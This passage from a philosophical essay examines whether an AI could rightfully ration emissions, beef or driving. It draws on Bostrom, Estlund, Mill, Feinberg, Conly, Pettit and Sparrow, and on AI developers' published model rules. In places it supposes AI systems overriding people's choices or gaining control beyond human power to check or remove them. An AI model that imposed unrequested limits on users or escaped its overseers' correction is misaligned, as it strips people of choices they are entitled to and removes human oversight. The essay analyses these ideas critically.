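In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tries to identify the kind of danger that would justify drastic control. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (mixed or moderately harmful). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual from committing a terrible crime, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the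 world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon and could not be deterred. In a population of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people. Punishing them afterwards would be too late, so states would have to catch them while they were still preparing, which Bostrom calls preventive policing.

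He illustrates it with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. An AI interprets the recordings and flags anything suspicious, and a human officer then decides whether to ask for an explanation, send a drone or do nothing. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 a person per year, less than 1 per cent of the world's output. Because the officers make the decisions, the AI is not a ruler and may not even be much of an enforcer. But if the software wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day, officers would have to review eight million innocent people, and they would be tempted to leave most of the decisions to the software.

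The forum post *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that continued technological development is not inevitable. Bostrom's argument does not require many such people, because some technologies might allow a single person to kill billions. He suggests that halving the number of people with apocalyptic motives might reduce this risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. The doubt about technology is a more serious problem for his argument. He thinks stopping development altogether is unrealistic, but he favours slowing the most dangerous lines of research, and any success in doing so weakens the case for the tags.

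Bostrom also imagines a "worse global warming", in which temperatures rise by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about three. Billions of people would each contribute a little to the disaster for a small private gain. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent of income might be enough to tempt half the world's population. Yet he says that this danger does not call for surveillance of individuals, because emissions take time to build up, governments can hold polluters to account afterwards, and it does not matter if a few escape. He says the world instead lacks a way to make all states take part, which he calls global governance. Readers who cite Bostrom in support of an AI that stops people driving are therefore arguing for nearly the opposite of what he says about warming.

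He also limits his argument to justifying a capacity to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, such as destroying a city, and not acts like driving to work or eating beef. He claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, and he does not judge whether the benefits of such surveillance would outweigh its dangers. The surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make everyone else timid and conventional, and a captured world government might never allow another to replace it.

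A black ball might leave only hours or days to respond, so a state would need to build the system beforehand and keep it on standby. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and says that building it carries a risk even if nobody intends to use it. He suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system can operate. On Pettit's view, people under such a system might lack freedom even if the AI running it never made a mistake.

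### "What makes you boss?"

Raz's test appears to imply that superior knowledge can give someone the right to give orders, which the philosopher David Estlund denies. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others what should be done. But in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he replies to anyone who claims power on that ground, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for inferring a right to power from superior knowledge.

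Estlund defended this point against the economist Bryan Caplan, who was sympathetic to giving economists more political power. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund wrote that reasonable citizens could doubt whether extra education makes people better at governing, given the history of such claims. Even if those doubts are mistaken, he thinks it is unjustified to expect everyone to accept rule by the educated, so his argument does not depend on experts often being wrong. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), he adds that bosses can be legitimate, but that "because I know best" is not a good enough justification.

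Estlund holds that a claim to expertise can justify authority only if it is generally acceptable, though it need not be acceptable to everyone, however crazy. Caplan finds this very close to a circular defence of democracy. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he replies that expertise is still a better justification for authority than "because there are more of us".

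He has a point about majorities, since 51 per cent of a country can be as wrong and overbearing as any expert. But the circularity charge is weaker against an AI than it seems, because people can distrust a particular AI for reasons unrelated to any attachment to voting. They may know that a company built it, that the company keeps its methods secret, or that no AI has ever run a country's climate policy.

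If a neighbour could calculate your proper emissions to the nearest kilogram, Raz's thesis taken alone would give her authority over you if obeying her would bring you closer to the right figure. Most people would agree with Estlund that she may advise you but has no business giving you orders. A defender of Raz could answer that she lacks the power to coordinate everyone else, which a public authority needs. But a government could give an AI that power, and the AI's right to rule would then come from the government's decision as much as from its own intelligence.

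*Raz on Authority and Democracy* (Rondel, 2012) argues that Raz's account of authority cannot explain where democratic authority comes from, and *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* reaches a similar conclusion. If a parliament and an AI issued identical quotas and people complied equally well with both, the two would be equally legitimate under Raz's normal justification thesis. Anyone who sees a difference in legitimacy thinks it depends on more than results.

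An experiment that Engel describes gives some support to Caplan's side. Participants did tedious work for a fixed income and paid a 30 per cent tax, which went to one of ten organisations. By default a lottery chose the recipient, but participants could pay for a system in which their votes counted. They paid more for systems that gave them more influence, and they evaded less tax under them. But most also believed, correctly, that other people would choose organisations they themselves found acceptable. Engel concludes that they wanted a say mainly to get the result they wanted.

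If that is true more widely, people might give up their say to an AI that delivered good results. But giving money to charity is much easier than giving up a car, and the participants may have trusted each other's choices because the stakes were low. The experiment also measures what people want, which doesn't settle who has a right to rule. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, complain that writers on automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance.

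Another objection concerns only results, not rights. *Estlund on Epistocracy* points out that different procedures may make different options feasible, so amateurs choosing imperfectly from a good set of options can do better than experts choosing perfectly from a worse one. For example, if people evade quotas they had no part in making, an AI's best achievable policy might cut emissions by 30 per cent, while a clumsier policy from an elected assembly cuts them by 40 per cent.

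### Checking a judge who knows more

Raz requires that people be able to know that an authority is legitimate. They do not need to understand its reasoning, just as a patient does not need to understand a surgeon's, but they need reliable grounds, usually a track record, for believing that obeying it serves them better than deciding for themselves.

An AI that manages electricity can build a track record quickly, because people can check its forecast of tomorrow's demand a day later. An AI that sets emissions quotas has to predict what the climate would be like in 2070 under two different policies. The world will follow only one of them, so nobody can observe the outcome of the other, and many of the people bound by the quota will die before the result is known. Success with electricity gives some reason for confidence, but forecasting demand a day ahead is very different from predicting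 how ice sheets will behave over decades.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that this problem affects almost every theory of good government. Democracies already delegate power to unelected experts, such as central bankers. That works because the legislature can monitor the bank, judge its performance and take the power back. This assumes that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Rost tests a hypothetical superintelligence with limited governing powers against six requirements and finds structural failures in four. He thinks better institutions could keep the AI's powers narrow and prevent a collapse if it fails, but he sees no institutional way yet to give citizens reasons they can understand or to avoid domination.

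He adds that safeguards which normally work independently would begin to fail together. A parliamentary committee may miss an error that a court catches, because each examines the decision differently. But if the AI cuts a region's quota by a fifth based on a soil model that no human can follow, the committee, the court and the engineers who could switch it off can only check the decision by asking the AI.

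People could instead ask a different AI, which might well find errors they miss. This is probably the best available answer. But the second AI's agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems, because large language models tend to learn from similar data, as Engel notes, and may miss the same errors. Engel is not very worried about models inventing facts when they help to write rules, because human supervisors are likely to notice, but this is reassuring only for rules that humans can still check.

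Rost's argument is about a superintelligence. It applies less to an AI that adjusts a motorway speed limit, because engineers can compare that AI's decisions with accident and pollution figures within weeks. The argument therefore most weakens the case for AI rule where that case looked strongest, in planetary decisions that are too complicated for people.

### Who gets which quota

Even a perfect, fully checkable forecast would leave the most contentious part of the job undone. If an AI establishes beyond doubt that three households must cut their combined emissions from 48 tonnes to 24, it still has to decide how much each household may emit.

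| Household | Emissions now | Everyone halves | Equal shares per household | Equal shares per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pensioner in a city flat | 4 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| A rural family of five | 20 | 10 | 8 | 15 |
| A wealthy couple who often fly | 24 | 12 | 8 | 6 |

Every column adds up to 24, so each rule has the same effect on the atmosphere. The couple can argue that halving requires the same proportional effort from everyone, and the family can argue that children need heating too. More data would show how much each household would suffer under each rule, but not how much weight to give to need, effort or past habits.

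A supporter of AI rule might answer that some divisions are fairer than others and that a wise enough AI would know which. Estlund would accept that some are fairer. But no later event will show whether the AI chose correctly, so people cannot build up the evidence that Raz's test requires. They can do so for power forecasts, which can be checked against the next day's demand.

Current AI systems differ in the moral choices they make. Engel tested four leading language models on versions of the trolley problem, in which one person can be sacrificed to save five. All four were more willing than human participants to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley towards one person. When the choice was to push someone off a bridge, or to let one patient die to save five others, Anthropic's model Claude was very hesitant, while the other three readily sacrificed the one. Engel attributes such differences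 to how the companies train their models, and much of that process is secret. Trolley problems are very different from setting emissions quotas, but a country that let one of these systems divide up its emissions would be adopting a company's moral choices without having discussed them.

In *Benevolent AI Is a Bad Idea* (2023), an essay in the magazine *Palladium*, the psychology researcher Miya Perry denies that there is a fixed set of human values for an AI to learn. She argues that what people call their values comes from upbringing, social strategy and a good deal of trauma, and shifts when their surroundings change. In her view, anyone who thinks they understand their own values completely will be surprised by how they behave in a sufficiently new situation. She also thinks that projects to protect people from themselves reduce their agency, whether or not anyone intends it. One everyday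 example she gives is being stuck at a red light behind a driverless car that drives too cautiously to make a permitted right turn.

She imagines a chatbot diary in place of a benevolent ruler. It asks a despondent young man what his bad evenings have in common until he recognises the pattern himself. It gives him no instructions, which makes it less directive than even the adviser that forecasts a city's pollution.

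Perry's argument counts heavily against an AI that tries to settle permanently how people should live. It is much less effective against a speed limit or a cap on sulphur from power stations, because these assume only that people don't want to be run over or poisoned. Perry also says little about people who cannot agree, a gap that some readers noticed. In a LessWrong discussion that the gears to ascension (2023) opened under the title *"Benevolent [ie, Ruler] AI is a bad idea" and a suggested alternative*, the commenter Viliam answers that humans are bad at coordinating, whatever their individual merits. He suggests telling an AI to prevent murder and torture and otherwise leave people alone, but concedes that even an AI this limited would need more power than anyone who wanted to commit those crimes. The gears to ascension doubts that a plan that starts by centralising power can durably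 guarantee everyone else's agency.

### Which role the argument supports

The argument for an AI adviser is very good because a council can use the AI's forecasts, compare them with human forecasts and still refuse its advice. The council therefore doesn't need to settle whether the AI has any right to rule. The main danger is that the council starts approving the AI's advice without reading it.

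The argument for an AI enforcer is good when people made the rule, the system's error rate is known and low, and complaints go to someone who can reverse its decisions. A cap on factory emissions with continuous monitoring could meet these conditions. A standing power to immobilise any car would need something like one of Bostrom's emergencies to justify it, and even in his imagined system a human officer makes the decision.

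Knowing more than people do would not give an AI the right to rule them, and people could hardly check whether an AI ruling the whole planet was serving them. At most, the argument supports delegating a task to an AI, as legislatures do with central banks. A parliament could set a country's carbon budget and the principle for dividing it, and let an AI recalculate the quotas each year by a published method. If the AI concluded that the budget was too generous, it could tell the parliament.

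## The paternalism objection

A household whose quota rules out a flight to Spain may complain that the government, or its AI, is treating adults like children. This complaint is nearly irrelevant to some limits. It is strongest against limits that exist only for the good of the person they restrict, and philosophers have given several reasons for thinking such limits wrong.

### Protecting people from themselves

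One of Mill's arguments against paternalism in *On Liberty* is that when society interferes in someone's private conduct, it will probably do so wrongly. He thought that even the most ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, while society has to rely on general assumptions, which may be false or may not fit the case.

A well-informed AI weakens the argument that people know their own interests best. If it has a man's blood tests, shopping receipts and ten years of heart-rate readings, it doesn't need to rely on general assumptions about men his age, and it may foresee a heart attack that he doesn't expect. It will know less than he does about what Sunday lunch with his daughters means to him, though it could ask him.

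Mill's other reason is stronger. He thought that choosing is part of living well, because people develop judgement and character by using them. He wrote that someone who lets the world choose his plan of life needs only the "ape-like" faculty of imitation. An AI dietician that picked every meal correctly would still take something valuable from a person who would rather choose for himself. But this is only a reason to leave people plenty of choices, not all of them. A ban on one dangerous kind of sausage, for example, still leaves a shopper with thousands of decisions a year.

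The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defended a stricter view in *Harm to Self* (1986). He held that competent adults are sovereign over their own lives in roughly the way that states are sovereign over their territory. A foreign army that marches uninvited across an empty corner of a country violates that country's sovereignty even if it damages nothing. Similarly, Feinberg thought that people have the final say over whatever falls within their own domain, even if the matter is trivial or they choose badly. On his view, restricting such a choice violates their sovereignty even if they have many other options.

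This sovereignty covers only choices that a person really makes. Mill imagined a man about to cross a bridge without knowing it is unsafe. He thought a passer-by would be justified in seizing the man if there was no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Feinberg developed the idea into soft paternalism, which permits interference with choices that are not voluntary enough, and brief interference to find out whether a choice is voluntary enough. An AI that followed it could delay an order for a toxic slimming pill until the buyer had read a warning. If he understood the warning and still wanted the pill, the AI would have to let the order through.

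Some recent philosophers think paternalism is wrong because of the attitude behind it. Seana Shiffrin, in *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000), describes paternalists as people who replace someone else's judgement with their own, which they consider better, on a matter that is properly the other person's to decide. Jonathan Quong, in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), says that paternalists try to benefit someone because they doubt that person's ability to look after their own interests. He thinks this fails to treat the person as a free and equal citizen, though stronger reasons can sometimes outweigh the wrong.

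Shiffrin's definition is broader than Dworkin's because the paternalist need not be acting for the other person's good. If a colleague takes over your presentation because he thinks you will bore the audience, he is paternalistic towards you even though he is acting for their benefit.

An AI's restrictions can be insulting even if the AI, like a thermostat, has no opinion of anyone. People decide to install the AI and to give its output priority over what users want. If they do this because they think users cannot run their own lives, they are insulting those users.

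### Conly's case for bans

Sarah Conly's *Against Autonomy* (2013) defends coercive paternalism. She starts from psychological findings that people are systematically too optimistic about their own risks and too easily swayed by what is in front of them. She thinks respecting people means treating them as they are, and she denies that acting on these findings insults anyone, because they apply to everybody, including experts and legislators.

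Conly wants the state to help people reach goals they already have, such as a long life, rather than impose an ideal way of life. She would ban the sale of cigarettes for that reason. Unlike the argument Berlin rejected, hers does not depend on the idea that the smoker's truer self has secretly agreed. She calls the ban coercion and says it is worth it. She also thinks nudges are manipulative and often too weak to help.

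A ban has to meet four conditions:

- The activity really conflicts with the person's own long-term goals.
- The ban would be effective in preventing it.
- The benefits are greater than the costs, which include distress and lost pleasure as well as money.
- No other measure would prevent the activity more efficiently.

Cigarettes are a plausible candidate for paternalistic restriction. Lifelong smokers lose about ten years of life on average, and most smokers say they would like to stop. Beef is a weaker candidate. Suppose a man eats one steak a week, and a strict ration that took away those steaks for fifty years would add a month to his life. He would give up 2,600 steaks and gain about 17 minutes of life for each. Many people who care about their health would refuse, and they wouldn't be making a mistake.

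An AI could apply Conly's conditions one person at a time. For example, it could block beef purchases only for customers whose hearts are at serious risk and who have said they want to see their grandchildren grow up. This would have a better balance of harms and benefits than a general ban because it would leave everyone else free to buy beef. But it would undermine her answer to the objection that paternalism is insulting, because the insult becomes more personal as the restrictions are fitted more precisely to individuals. A law against selling cigarettes treats everyone as equally fallible, whereas designers who block one man's purchases have decided that he, unlike his neighbour, can't be trusted to choose what he eats.

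The condition about long-term goals is also hard to check. The AI could infer from what the man buys that he prefers steak, or from what he said on New Year's Day that he prefers a long life. He probably wants both, and someone has to decide how much of one he should give up for the other. Conly can reply that a legislator considering the question calmly will often weigh the two better than a hungry man at a counter. Feinberg would say that the man is entitled to weigh them himself, even if he does it badly.

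### Three reasons to ration beef

Suppose an AI limits everyone to 200 grams of beef a week. It might do this to protect people's hearts, to reduce emissions, or because everyone has asked for a limit that nobody will keep on their own. A shopper would see the same message at the till in all three cases, but we can find out what the limit is for by looking at cases where these purposes lead to different results.

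| Purpose of the ration | A man with heart disease wants to buy his neighbour's unused beef ration | Bacon, which is bad for the heart but causes much lower emissions than beef | Everyone votes to drop the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eaters' health | The AI blocks the sale | It rations bacon too | It keeps the limit if people are still healthier with it |
| The climate | It allows the sale, because the total amount of beef is unchanged | It mostly leaves bacon alone | It keeps the limit, because emissions also harm people who have no vote |
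| A common request | It does whatever people asked for | It rations bacon only if people asked for that | It drops the limit |

Only the health ration is plainly paternalistic, and Mill's, Feinberg's and Quong's objections all apply to it. A defender might say that the ration also protects taxpayers, who pay to treat heart patients. But a tax on beef could cover that cost, and there would then be no reason to stop people who had paid it from eating more.

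The climate ration restricts what a person eats in order to protect others, such as farmers in drought-prone regions. He may object that his dinner is no concern of the designers, but that objection fails if its emissions are their concern. Under Shiffrin's definition, however, the ration can be paternalistic towards him even though it helps somebody else. It is paternalistic if what he eats is properly his own decision and the AI takes it over because its designers think he judges badly. The dispute then depends on whether one person's dinner does enough harm to concern anyone else.

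The ration by common request works like a compulsory helmet rule in Schelling's hockey league. Mill discussed a similar case in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). Suppose factory workers would all be better off working nine hours a day instead of ten, but each could earn extra by working the tenth hour if the others stopped at nine. The workers could not secure the shorter day separately, so a law limiting hours would "give effect to" their judgement about their own interests rather than overrule it. A worker who preferred ten hours would still have the complaint that he never agreed, but not that the law treated him as incompetent.

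The case for a common limit on beef depends on why nobody keeps to it alone. If the aim is to protect the climate, a common limit helps because one person giving up beef achieves very little unless others do the same. But someone who gives it up for his heart gets the whole benefit whatever his neighbours eat. If he keeps failing, the problem is temptation, and a lock that he switches on in his own shopping app would solve it. An AI could offer that lock to everyone who wanted a health ration without binding the few who didn't.

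### Acts that do harm only in sum

The harm principle supports the climate ration only if eating beef harms others, and a single steak does not seem to harm anybody. Mill thought that society should tolerate conduct that breaks no specific duty to the public and causes no "perceptible hurt to any assignable individual", and nobody could identify a person hurt by one steak.

In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong imagined driving a car that uses a lot of petrol, just for fun. He considered many moral principles that might forbid the drive and found none that did. Climate change will happen whether or not he takes the drive, and the drive could not cause it alone. He compared it to pouring a quart of water into a river that is already going to flood. He still thought that governments must deal with climate change and that individuals should press them to do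 so.

Opponents of limits therefore get less support from his argument than they might expect. If one person's restraint achieves nothing, only a common limit can work. But his argument does create a difficulty for whoever enforces the limit, because the driver can ask why the state is stopping *him* when, even by the state's own account, his drive makes no difference.

One reply is that the drive does make a difference on average. In *The Mortality Cost of Carbon* (2021), the economist Daniel Bressler estimated that every 4,434 extra tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 would cause one additional death by the end of the century. A drive that burns a little over four litres of petrol emits about 10 kilograms, so roughly 443,000 such drives would cause one death. If each death takes away 20 years of life, one drive shortens other people's lives by an average of about 24 minutes in total.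 The estimate is very uncertain, but even a tenth of that would be a real harm to cause for an idle pleasure. The philosopher Avram Hiller (2011) reached a similar conclusion by a different method, comparing the expected harm of a Sunday drive to that of ruining someone's afternoon.

Derek Parfit gave a different reply in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that raises the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. Together they cause agony, yet any one of them could truthfully say that no victim would notice if he stopped. It would be absurd to conclude that nobody is doing anything wrong. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do serious harm.

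In *Harm to Others* (1984), Feinberg worked out how the law should handle what he called accumulative harms. One factory's waste may not harm a large river, but the waste from twenty may kill the fish. A ban on all waste would go too far, because the river can absorb some of it. Lawmakers therefore have to decide how much waste is tolerable overall and divide that amount among the factories, considering fairness and how useful each factory is. An owner who exceeds his share then wrongs the others, even if his excess would have been harmless alone.

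On this view, the harm principle can support rationing beef, but not banning it unless even small amounts would be too much. The view also fits a less famous passage in *On Liberty*, where Mill allows society to compel people to bear their fair share of "any other joint work necessary to the interest of the society". The river is an imperfect model for the climate, since there is no clear amount of carbon that the atmosphere can absorb without harm, and each extra tonne makes matters slightly worse. Individual emissions therefore count, for the reason Bressler's kind of calculation gives, but on Feinberg's reasoning people may still have a right to some of them.

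The problem with this solution is that it extends the harm principle to much more of what people do. Taking long showers, having a third child and buying cut flowers all do some harm when many people do them. Nobody in Mill's day could have traced most of these effects, but an AI that tracked the habits of eight billion people would find such combined harms everywhere. If every one of them justified a limit, the principle would protect very little freedom.

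Mill answered that society should put up with some inconvenience for the sake of freedom. To justify a limit, the AI should therefore have to show that the total harm is serious, not just above zero, that the person is using more than a fair share, and that the limit would not hurt them more than it helps others. A beef ration could pass that test, but a limit on the number of children would be much less likely to, because few decisions matter more to people than how many children to have.

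### The green Grand Inquisitor

In Dostoyevsky's story, Christ returns to earth in sixteenth-century Seville and the Inquisitor has him arrested. The Inquisitor tells Christ that he thought too highly of people when he left them free to choose, because most are too weak for freedom and will gladly surrender it to whoever feeds them. He says a small elite will bear the burden of knowing good from evil, and everyone else will live like happy children.

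Coeckelbergh puts an AI in the Inquisitor's place. The AI rules because people are supposedly unfit to rule, so the insult that Shiffrin and Quong describe extends to all of humanity.

People who look unfit have often not reasoned badly. The ten who overused their shared resource are an example, and an enforcer could have held them to a common limit without regarding any of them as a child. The Inquisitor's diagnosis fits better where people misjudge distant risks or give in to temptation. Conly would correct those mistakes with particular bans that have to meet her conditions, not with a general guardian.

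Humanity is also not a single person harming himself. Imagine an island of a thousand adults, with no children and no neighbours, who all vote to burn the peat that keeps the sea out. They want the warmth, and they know that the island will flood in forty years. An AI that stopped them would be acting paternalistically towards the group. But Coeckelbergh himself points out that in the real world some people contribute much more to climate change and benefit more from it, while many of those it hurts have little power to do anything about it. He objects to saying that everyone is responsible, because that hides those with "bigger hands" in the problem. If he is right, an AI that restrained the heaviest emitters would mostly be protecting some people from others, and anyone who objected to its rule would need a reason other than paternalism.

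### Nudges and hypernudges

Coeckelbergh thinks that an AI would be paternalistic even if it only nudged people and forbade nothing, because somebody else would decide what is good for them. Even a nudge as mild as making meatless dishes easier to choose, he argues, bypasses people's own reasoning. He still thinks that some combination of coercion and nudging by governments seems necessary, because climate change will get worse if people simply do as they like.

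A canteen that hides the cakes to keep its customers from gaining weight is paternalistic. The word fits less well if the canteen puts the lentils first to cut emissions, because the purpose is then to help other people. The remaining objection is that the canteen is manipulating its customers, which can be wrong whoever benefits.

Thaler and Sunstein reply that some dish has to come first, so the canteen cannot avoid influencing people and may as well do it helpfully. This is true, but some influences are much stronger than others. The economists Felix Ebeling and Sebastian Lotz (2015) tested a default on more than 40,000 German households looking at electricity contracts online. About 7 per cent of the contracts sold were green when customers had to tick a box to get green electricity, compared with about 69 per cent when the box was already ticked. The green contract cost slightly more,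 and anyone could refuse it with a click.

Many of these customers may have had no strong preference and been content to follow the supplier's suggestion, or many may not have noticed the box. The sales figures can't show which, and the difference matters because only customers who noticed the box had a real chance to disagree. A sentence beside the box explaining why the supplier had ticked it would answer much of Coeckelbergh's objection.

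That remedy works much less well for what the legal scholar Karen Yeung calls a "hypernudge" in her 2017 paper of that name. Lines painted on a road are fixed and the same for every driver, whereas a hypernudge uses large amounts of data to arrange choices differently for each person, and keeps rearranging them as the person responds. The system also adjusts to trends in the whole population and sends the data it collects to its operator, who may use it for other purposes.

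A food-ordering app, for example, might discover that one customer orders lentils after a bad night's sleep if a photograph of them appears first, and that her brother orders them if he sees that his friends have. Both can still order beef, but neither could say why they no longer do. If an ordinary default moved three in ten customers to lentils and the app moved nine in ten, the app would reduce beef sales almost as much as a ban would. But a ban is public, so people can read it, complain about it and vote against the politicians who passed it, whereas these two don't know that the app has influenced them. Yeung also doubts that clicking "I agree" makes such a system legitimate, because people cannot realistically foresee what they are agreeing to.

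A hypernudge is therefore hard to place in the table of restrictions on drivers. It looks mild because it leaves people's options open, but it ranks among the most severe restrictions if the measure is how many people still take those options. For anyone who cares about autonomy, a transparent and well-enforced ration may be less intrusive than a hypernudge.

### What developers tell their models

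The companies behind two of the best-known AI models have given them rules much closer to Mill's view than to the Inquisitor's. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which the company uses in training, tells Claude to respect people's right to make their own choices, "even if this potentially means harming themselves or their interests". If someone plans a legal but very dangerous activity, Claude may express concern but should accept that the decision is theirs. The document also asks Claude to care about users' long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. It treats harm to others separately, comparing Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect other people.

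Anthropic also rules out manipulation, which it defines as influencing people by illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency. This is nearly the same as Coeckelbergh's complaint about nudges. Anthropic adds that Claude should be cautious because it talks to so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing so.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the equivalent document for the models in ChatGPT, lets a model push back politely on a bad idea but tells it to respect the user's final decision. In the October 2025 version, the model must not act as an enforcer of laws or morality, and it must never take actions aimed directly at benefiting humanity unless someone explicitly instructs it to. A user who asks for a tobacco company's business plan should get it without having to defend the venture's ethics. Conly would ban the company's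 product, but even she might not want a chatbot to impose that ban. The summaries of the December 2025 and August 2026 updates in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to these rules.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the reason for them. The company aims to benefit humanity but does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own. If the models used OpenAI's view of what is good for society to decide which instructions to obey, the company would be settling moral questions for a vast number of people. OpenAI is raising against itself an objection close to the one Estlund makes against rule by experts.

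A model that followed either document would not make itself a green Leviathan, but it is less clear whether it would work for one. OpenAI gives the businesses that build on its models broad latitude to restrict users, trusting that those who are too strict will lose customers in an open market. That check would not apply to a government that rations beef, because it has no competitors. OpenAI does commit to not letting anyone use its models for mass surveillance or to undermine human autonomy, and Anthropic says that businesses may limit what Claude does for users but may not turn it against users' basic interests. These rules would exclude the worst schemes, but probably not a lawful and modest quota. Anthropic's document also covers only its general-access models, and the company says that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Both companies admit that their models do not always behave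 as intended.

Teenagers get more protection, as they do in Mill, who applied his principle only to adults. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced rules for users aged 13 to 17, under which the model should refuse to take part in dangerous activities or substance misuse and should encourage these users to involve parents or other trusted adults. Recognising teenagers is difficult, and an adult mistaken for one gets the paternalism that the rest of the document is meant to prevent. Anthropic warns Claude against guessing a user's age from weak evidence for much the same reason that Feinberg would, which is that competent adults have the right to make their own choices.

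In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) propose AI systems that go beyond avoiding harm and support "human and ecological flourishing". The group includes people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They accept that such a system could become paternalistic if it had hidden values, pushed users towards a narrow range of values and presented this as benevolence. To guard against this, they distinguish guidance that users have consented to from technocratic imposition. When a woman asks an AI to help her eat less beef, she authorises it to bring her daily choices into line with her own deeper goals, but it would be imposition if the developer set that goal for her.

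This kind of consent does not settle every case, even when only one person is involved. Someone may turn on a strict lock in January and demand in June that the AI release it, and it is not obvious which instruction reflects her deeper goal. Waiting a day before opening the lock would respect both instructions better than ignoring either.

The distinction is harder to apply to groups. Laukkonen and colleagues want users and communities to be able to decide which goals a system pursues, but a town may choose a goal that some residents reject, and its guidance is then imposed on them. Human and ecological flourishing can also conflict. A man might authorise an AI to help him open a chain of steakhouses. He would fully consent to the guidance, but it would raise emissions. Anyone who wants the AI to refuse, or to cap the beef he can buy, has to appeal to the harm he does to others and explain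 who has the right to stop him.

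## The domination objection

Suppose an AI caps the beef that the steakhouse owner can buy, and the cap protects farmers in drought-prone regions. The cap isn't paternalistic, because it exists for other people's sake. But if nothing except the AI's own goals would stop it from closing his restaurants next year for a worse reason, he has a complaint even if the cap is justified. Philosophers in the republican tradition call this kind of unchecked power domination.

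### Pettit's theory

The word "domination" comes from *dominus*, the Roman term for a slave's master. In an interview with Persuasion, Philip Pettit takes the standard example of a slave with a kindly master and supposes that the master is also so gullible that the slave can easily outwit him. Pettit says the slave is still unfree.

On the standard definition, one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could make. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) counts an agent as interfering if it removes an option, replaces it with a different one (usually by attaching a penalty), misrepresents it, or credibly threatens to do any of these. An AI that rations petrol would therefore interfere with a driver if it locked the pump, fined her for filling up, or falsely told her the pump was empty.

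Pettit thinks that power over any choice may be bad to some degree, but that it becomes clearly objectionable when it extends to the basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house, associating with others and managing one's own affairs. An AI that decides who may travel threatens people's freedom in this sense, while one that picks the music in a lift does not.

Pettit calls power arbitrary when it is unchecked, whereas in everyday English an arbitrary decision is a random or unreasonable one. In his sense, even a wise decision can be an exercise of arbitrary power. In *Republicanism* (1997), he called interference arbitrary if nothing forced it to track the interests of the people affected, as they judged them. In later work he writes of "uncontrolled" interference instead, as Simpson (2017) points out in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*. An AI whose design forced it to serve people's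 interests as they saw them might pass the older test, but it would fail the newer one unless people also controlled it.

Simpson explains control with an example. You give a friend the key to your drinks cabinet and make him promise to return it no sooner than 24 hours after you ask for it. If he makes you wait to keep that promise, he interferes with your choice on terms you set. If he makes you wait because he has decided that you drink too much, he dominates you, even though you wait just as long.

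A law can resemble the first arrangement. No citizen can control the law alone without dominating everyone else, so Pettit requires that each citizen have an equal share of influence over the government, and that the people be ready to resist a government that stops responding to them. A citizen who voted against a carbon tax still has to pay it, but the tax office doesn't dominate her if she and her fellow citizens control what it may do. Critics doubt that one vote among millions amounts to control, and it isn't obvious why having the same tiny influence as everyone else would give her control.

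Pettit uses an "eyeball test" to decide how much protection is enough. People pass it if they can look each other in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to each other because of the other's power to interfere. The test concerns reasons rather than feelings, since a timid person may fear a harmless neighbour and a brave slave may not fear his master. Suppose a farmer needs a permit to burn diesel. She has good reason to defer to an official who can refuse it without explanation, but not if the law specifies exactly who qualifies and a court will enforce it.

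### Becoming an AI's pet

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if computers ever got control, they might keep humans as pets "if we're lucky". Research on "friendly AI" tries to make that outcome depend less on luck by ensuring that a superintelligent machine would care about human welfare. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people would be unfree even if this research succeeded. His argument has four steps:

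1. People are unfree if another agent can interfere arbitrarily in their choices, whether or not it ever does.
2. A superintelligence could interfere in human choices whenever it wanted to.
3. Humans could not resist it or remove it, because it would outwit them.
4. Its power would therefore be unchecked, and humans would be unfree however well it behaved.

The third step comes from the people he is criticising. They worry about making a superintelligence friendly because they expect nobody could restrain an unfriendly one.

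A defender of friendly AI could answer that the AI would interfere with people only when this was in their interests. Sparrow replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, and that power used for people's good is compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it.

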